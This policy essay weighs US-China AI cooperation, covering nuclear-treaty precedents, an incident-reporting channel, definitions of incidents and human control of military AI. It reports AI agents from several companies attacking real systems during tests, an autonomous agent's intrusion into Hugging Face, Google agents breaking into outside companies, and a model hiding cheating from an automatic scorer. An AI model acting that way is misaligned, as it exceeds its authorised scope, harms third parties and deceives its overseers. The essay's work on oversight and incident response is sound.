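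The suppliers therefore can't force either power to sign, but they could police an agreement that both powers wanted. There is a Cold War model for this. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting to agree on export rules.

Taiwan is the most awkward case because Beijing would not accept it as a separate member. Nuclear diplomats have found ways around this problem. Governments could sign the 1963 test ban in Washington, London or Moscow, so Taiwan signed in Washington without Moscow having to recognize it. The IAEA still inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a member. Inspectors could monitor Taiwan's chip factories under a similar arrangement.

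### Open-weight models and countries outside the agreement

A limit on training may do little good if companies can publish the weights of any model that stays under the limit, since people in any country can then use the model. For now, the United States and China could deal with much of this problem alone, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. They could agree that a model must pass safety tests for hacking and biological weapons before its developer publishes the weights.

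This would be a big sacrifice for China, since free models are its main offer to developing countries. Still, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that some experts took Xi's July remarks on keeping AI under control as a hint of future restrictions. Washington, however, currently exempts Chinese open-weight models from the testing arrangement it applies to American companies, according to the same report. Poorer countries that rely on free Chinese models might also see the rule as two rich AI powers protecting their customer base from competition.

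Over time, countries outside the agreement could also train dangerous models. Suppose one of them has 1% of the world's AI computing power and the United States has 75%. If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, then in about 2.4 years that country could train a model that would take all of America's chips to train today. All the countries other than the United States and China have about 10% combined, so if they pooled their chips, they could do this in a little over a year.

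Progress in algorithms would probably slow if American and Chinese companies held back, since they do much of the research, but other countries could buy more chips in the meantime. As a rough estimate, a two-country limit would probably hold for a year or two before it needed more members, which is an argument for writing the terms for admitting them at the start.

### How the nuclear treaties widened

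The three original members of the Limited Test Ban Treaty signed it in August 1963, and more than 100 countries had signed by the time it took effect in October. Most of them had no bombs to test, so they gave up nothing by signing. They would also have benefited from the cleaner air without signing.

The two countries that mattered most, France and China, were both developing nuclear weapons and refused to join the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Beijing called it a fraud that protected the superpowers' monopoly. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. It knows from experience how a deal between the two leading powers looks to a country that is trying to catch up, and in an AI agreement with the United States, it would be one of the leaders.

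The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required much more of other countries, so they bargained harder. It bans the spread of nuclear weapons and recognizes as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested one before 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Over the next ten months, countries without nuclear weapons won stronger promises of help with civilian nuclear power and a binding commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 members.

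Some important countries joined much later, on varied terms.

| Country | Joined the NPT | What it gave up | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1991 | Six finished bombs, which it had dismantled | Easier access to nuclear trade and diplomacy |
| China | 1992 | Very little, since it kept its weapons | Recognition as one of five nuclear powers |
| Ukraine | 1994 | The Soviet warheads on its territory | Reactor fuel, money and security assurances |

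The promises to these and other members were not equally reliable. Russia joined in the assurances to Ukraine, then seized Crimea 20 years later. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, so many countries feel that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

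Ryan is right that the nuclear institutions included rivals from the start, which counts against a coalition that adds China later. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty before taking it to other countries, so the precedent supports a US-China core more than the UN process he prefers. The treaty also shows the danger of a fixed membership list. India tested its first device seven years after the cutoff for recognition as a nuclear power, so it could never join as one, which it regards as discrimination. An AI agreement would do better to set the same technical conditions for any country that wants to develop frontier models.

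Countries that agreed not to develop such models would want something in return, probably access and training, judging by their submissions to the UN. The obvious offer is access to advanced models that stay on American or Chinese servers, because members could use them without being able to remove the safeguards. But the supplier could cut off that access, as India feared. To be worth signing for, the offer would need to limit cutoffs to a few listed grounds and require notice except in an emergency.

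## Which first steps could work with little trust?

An agreement that other countries can join later still has to begin with something that Washington and Beijing would do while they distrust each other. A good first step would pass five tests:

1. Both countries gain from it.
2. A country that keeps its promise loses little if the other cheats.
3. Each country can see whether the other complies.
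4. It exposes no military or commercial secrets.
5. It makes a stronger step easier later.

### The candidates

Both governments have already promised a channel for AI incidents, an idea Ruhl proposed in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). The most detailed design is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose placing the channel inside a standing dialogue, which would also be used to agree on definitions and review incidents afterwards.

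Bessent says that Trump and Xi want humans involved in major military actions, and the two governments could turn that aim into a precise rule. They could also warn each other about nonstate groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent said the September talks covered such groups, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026).

MacCarthy and Schonander propose exchanging methods for testing models, and Ruhl would add advance notice of major training runs. Jordan Ryan wants governments to start designing verification now, and American and Chinese researchers could do that work together. Lifland proposes that the United States pause first and then negotiate a joint slowdown. A short mutual pause would be a smaller version of his plan.

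| Step | Do both gain? | Is little lost if the other cheats? | Can each see compliance? | Are secrets safe? | Does it help the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working incident channel | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A little |
| Human control of other major military decisions | Yes, if it prevents accidents | Less so | No | Partly | A little |
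| Warnings about nonstate groups | Yes | Yes | Partly | Often not | Yes |
| Common testing methods | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly, with care | Yes |
| Notice of very large training runs | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Joint research on verification | Later | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Very much |
| Short mutual pause | Only if both fear the same danger | No | Not yet | No | Yes |

Common testing requires little trust because neither country has to rely on the other. MacCarthy and Schonander want each government to adopt a method only if it finds it useful, so there is little to cheat on. The two countries could start with tests for loss of control and leave tests for biological weapons until later, since a detailed test could help someone build such a weapon.

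A warning about a terrorist group may reveal how an intelligence agency learned of it. The two governments also disagree about who poses a threat. Beijing might consider people who spread political rumors dangerous, and Washington would not want to help it find dissidents, so an agreement would have to cover weapons and cyberattacks but not speech.

Ruhl took the idea of notice for training runs from a 1971 US-Soviet agreement that included warnings of planned missile launches. The governments could start from a threshold of around 10^26 operations, which South Korea's rules and a Chinese technical framework both use to single out advanced systems, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. But they would need to lower it every year as algorithms improve. Notice would also let a rival know when to expect a stronger AI system, and in Armstrong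 and colleagues' race model, teams took more risks when they knew each other's capabilities.

A mutual pause is the worst first step, because neither country can yet check whether the other is complying, and one that kept its promise could lose months of progress. Joint research on verification could eventually make such checks possible. Engineers could do this research on a small cluster built for it, so neither side would have to open a real data center.

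### What counts as an incident?

The incident channel is the furthest along, but a week after the governments announced it, Bessent told Axios that he still planned to propose a notification process. Most urgently, the governments need to define what counts as an incident.

Washington initially proposed covering incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026) in *Bessent*. An undated brief, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, sets specific and rather low thresholds. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose their own criteria for an international response and criticize existing laws, including California's SB 53, for mostly applying only after harm has occurred. The table applies each definition to the July attack on Hugging Face.

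| Definition | What triggers a report | Does the July attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's proposal | A possible effect on national security | Doubtful |
| Elmgren and Koh | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Probably not |
| Undated brief | Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour | Perhaps, depending on the cost of repairs |
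| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, with a separate trigger for deceiving the developer | Only if hiding cheating from an automatic scorer counts as deceiving the developer |
| Gomez and colleagues | Among other things, loss of developer control, even if nobody is hurt | Yes |

Gomez and colleagues borrow a rule from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. They would apply the same rule to three AI events: a developer losing control of a model, a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and someone taking a model's weights. They would also assess small incidents with the same root cause together. That would suit the events of 2026, when agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all attacked real systems during tests. Each case did limited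 damage, but together they suggested an industry-wide problem.

Their criteria are not foolproof. In a trial on ten incidents, the framework classified five as needing an international response and two as needing an alert. It discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

A workable agreement could require governments to report a few events like these and leave other reports to their judgment. Elmgren and Koh would keep the whole channel voluntary because that is easier to accept. But a government that failed to report would then not be violating the agreement, and the Chinese commentary on the November talks included a call for consequences in such cases. The rule on stolen weights would mostly affect American companies, since Chinese companies tend to publish their weights.

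### Who sends the message, who answers and how soon?

For the US, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, which already runs a center for exchanging nuclear notifications. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers, would supply the expertise. For China, they suggest pairing the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, which could get a message to engineers without first sending it up the political hierarchy.

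They prefer civilian offices because military lines are especially likely to go unanswered during a dispute. Calls on the existing defense line also require 48 hours' notice. The line has sometimes worked, though. Ruhl notes that American officials reportedly used it in 2020 to assure Beijing that no surprise attack was coming. A civilian channel would still need a quick way to reach the armed forces if an AI agent broke into a military network.

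The Treasury has led the American side of the talks so far, but it has neither the technical staff nor the diplomatic infrastructure this design requires. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and authorize a response, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

The undated brief gives a government 48 hours from the incident to report it. That deadline is too slow for an attack in progress, and impossible to meet if nobody notices the attack within 48 hours. It would be better for the deadline to run from when a government has good reason to suspect an incident. The government could then send a few lines within two hours and a fuller account within a day. The officer who receives the message should be able to acknowledge it without political approval.

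These deadlines mean little if companies don't report incidents to their own governments. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger works only if someone has the data to notice it. As of July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Beijing may therefore learn of an accident more easily than Washington, although its main rules don't cover models that companies haven't offered to the public.

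### How would each side know a message is real?

A forged warning could be worse than none, for example if criminals used one to persuade Beijing to disconnect a payment system. Written messages are safer than calls because AI can imitate an official's voice. The two offices could exchange public keys in person, then sign their messages with the matching private keys. They would need to use the newer post-quantum standards in case the weaknesses announced in December affect older signatures. If Beijing distrusted an American standard, the offices could sign every message with both an American and a Chinese method, and accept it only if both signatures were valid.

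A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. Regular tests can at least show that someone is answering. Elmgren and Koh want routine exchanges between emergencies. If one side left a test message unanswered, the other would see the breach at once. Longer exercises would also help. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) recommends that AI companies and regulators follow the example of Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers, who once practiced a joint response to a simulated earthquake.

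The first message needs only practical facts, such as when the incident began, which systems it affects, which network addresses the traffic comes from, whether the developer has stopped it, and what the recipient should do. It could leave out the company's name, the model's code and weights, and any unpatched flaw. Elmgren and Koh would also exclude intelligence and arguments about blame.

Both governments should agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The European Union's code for AI companies has the same principle, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A company that reports an incident should keep its logs for later review.

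### If agents attack a foreign company

Suppose the servers attacked in July had belonged to a Chinese bank. When the agents broke in around July 10, OpenAI would not have noticed, so the US government would have had nothing to report.

The bank announces the intrusion on July 16 and may know a good deal by then. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already worked out that an autonomous agent carried out the whole attack, but did not know whose agent it was. Beijing would want to ask Washington whether an American company was responsible, but under Bessent's description of the channel, Washington would not have to answer.

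If Washington had to answer, it could send the bank's network addresses to the leading companies and have them search their logs. OpenAI might then have found the cause up to four days earlier. Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident and that the company was shutting down the agents, and it could list the passwords the bank should change.

Beijing might not believe this, since a spy agency would tell the same story. If the attack stopped when Washington said it would, that would be some evidence, as would a later report by outside investigators with access to the logs. Neither would be proof, but Beijing would at least have an explanation to check before deciding whether to retaliate.

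A duty to answer also creates a problem for intelligence agencies. If Washington always admits to corporate accidents and then refuses to discuss one attack, its silence suggests that a spy agency was behind it. The governments could avoid this by limiting the question to whether a company's system had escaped its control. Washington could then truthfully answer "no" if the attacker was either a criminal or an American agency. This protects secrets, but a "no" would not reassure Beijing much.

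A warning could create another security problem if the agents used an unknown software flaw. Describing the flaw would help the bank, but it would also give Chinese intelligence a way into unpatched American systems. Washington could first share the signs of an intrusion and a temporary defense, then disclose the flaw once a fix was available.

A company can also keep an incident quiet. In May, Google's agents broke into three outside companies during a test meant to target a fictional one. Google confirmed this only in September, on the same weekend that Bessent proposed the alert system (Gibson, *Google agents attack outside companies*, 2026). If the victims had been Chinese, even the best-designed channel would have been useless until Google told Washington.

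### If a model finds a dangerous secret

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 are a harder case. They are in mathematics that protects parts of the internet, though the companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies found them separately while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Lü (2026) reports in *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* that the companies restricted access to the research and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery.

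This was not an incident under most of the definitions above, because no model malfunctioned and nobody misused one. But it affected national security, so it could have fallen under Washington's original proposal.

One argument for telling Beijing is that banks and hospitals around the world depend on shared encryption standards, so a failure in one country could spread. Another is that a Chinese laboratory could make the same discovery, and Washington would want to hear about it. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

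But revealing the method would have been reckless. Chinese intelligence could have used it to read American messages, including ones it had already recorded, before American organizations changed their systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish changing their systems until the first half of 2027. Chinese mathematicians would have known where to look if they had learned which algorithm was affected. American agencies might also have wanted to exploit the weakness.

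The United States could safely give Beijing only the advice to switch to the post-quantum standards, and the US government made that advice public in its December 2 warning. A private message a few days earlier would have added little and might have leaked, so the incident channel would rightly have been almost useless here.

Anthropic had openly published other cryptographic results in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which endangered systems in use. Governments could make a similar distinction, sharing a discovery freely when it exposes nobody and otherwise sharing only the advice people need to protect themselves.

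A government could call any embarrassing accident a security secret, so an exception should cover how an attack works but not the fact that one is under way. If a laboratory's agent began using the December weaknesses against foreign banks, its government would still have to warn the other country, even if it refused to explain the mathematics.

### What could "a human being involved" mean?

The Shenzhen understanding has an even more basic problem of definition. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, but in the same sentence said that AI should not act autonomously in "major" ones. Lawder and Chiacu report that he later said no major operation should begin "without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither country has explained how this would work.

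The phrase could describe at least four arrangements.

| What the person does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sets limits and switches the system on | An officer activates a missile defense overnight | Nobody reviews each shot |
| Watches and can stop it | A crew supervises a swarm of drones | The crew may notice a mistake too late |
| Approves each attack | An officer confirms targets that a model chose | Approval can become automatic |
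| Makes the decision using independent information | A commander checks a second source before ordering a strike | Too slow against an incoming missile |

Approval is a much weaker safeguard when officers have to review targets quickly. If a model proposes 180 targets an hour and one officer reviews them all, the officer has 20 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to find out why the model chose a target, let alone to challenge the choice.

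To turn the understanding into a rule, the governments would have to publish one text in both languages that lists the decisions it covers. Nuclear weapons are the obvious place to start, since both countries have already accepted that humans should control the decision to use them. The rule could say that only a person may decide to use a nuclear weapon and that no AI system may issue a launch order. It could also require at least one source of attack warnings that doesn't depend on AI, which would settle part of what the 2024 statement left unclear.

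"Major" could then mean any attack on the other country's territory, satellites or nuclear command system, and any cyberattack meant to cut off power or water. The rule could require a named commander to approve each of these operations, with time to question the model's advice and authority to reject it. Defenses against incoming missiles would probably need an exemption, or neither military would agree.

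Neither government could check the other's software, but if an American drone fired on a Chinese ship, the rule would let Beijing ask which officer had approved the shot. Washington might lie, but if it could not produce a name or a record, it would be admitting that it had broken the rule or that the drone had malfunctioned.

### Could easy steps create false reassurance?

Critics can object that modest steps make people feel safer than they are. Officials might take a quiet channel as evidence that AI is under control, or use it as a reason not to pass laws.

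Silence on an incident-reporting channel would be weak evidence that no incident had occurred. If, hypothetically, there were a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given month, developers noticed half of all incidents, and governments passed on half of those, the other country would learn of only a quarter of incidents. After a month without a message, the chance that an incident had occurred would still be about 16%. The result would be similar for any channel that misses most incidents.

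The best reply is that refusing easy steps does not make hard ones more likely. Nothing suggests that Trump would accept a limit on development if the incident channel did not exist. Easy steps also show, with little effort, whether harder ones are worth trying, since a government that won't answer a test message is unlikely to let inspectors into its data centers. The governments could reduce the risk of false reassurance by publishing how many tests each side answered and letting the arrangement expire after two years unless they renewed it.

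I would add one condition that neither government has accepted, which is that they keep working on limits while the channel is being built.

### A plausible order

1. **Open and test the channel.** Each government names an office, exchanges keys and answers test messages every week. This could fail almost immediately if neither capital gives its office enough authority, or later if Beijing stops answering during a dispute over Taiwan or sanctions.
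2. **Define incidents and require companies to report them.** The governments agree on a short list of events that they always report, including attacks by nonstate groups. The likeliest obstacle on the American side is Congress, which has not passed a national reporting law. In China it may be officials who do not want to report bad news.
3. **Compare tests for loss of control.** Engineers begin with published methods. In Geneva in 2024, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. The same mismatch could spoil this step.
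4. **Write the nuclear rule, then define other major decisions.** The nuclear part should be fairly easy. The rest could fail if either military refuses to limit weapons that it expects to need in a war over Taiwan.
5. **Research verification together.** American and Chinese engineers try to cheat each other's monitoring devices on a shared test cluster. Export controls could block the equipment, or either government could suspect the other of using the project to spy.
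6. **Give notice of very large training runs.** This depends on the research producing a way to check notices without revealing how a model works. It could also fail if the threshold falls behind improvements in algorithms.
7. **Try a short mutual pause.** A 60-day pause on the largest runs would test the whole system. It should wait until each side can detect a secret run within a few weeks, and it could still fail if either leader thinks that those 60 days would decide the race.
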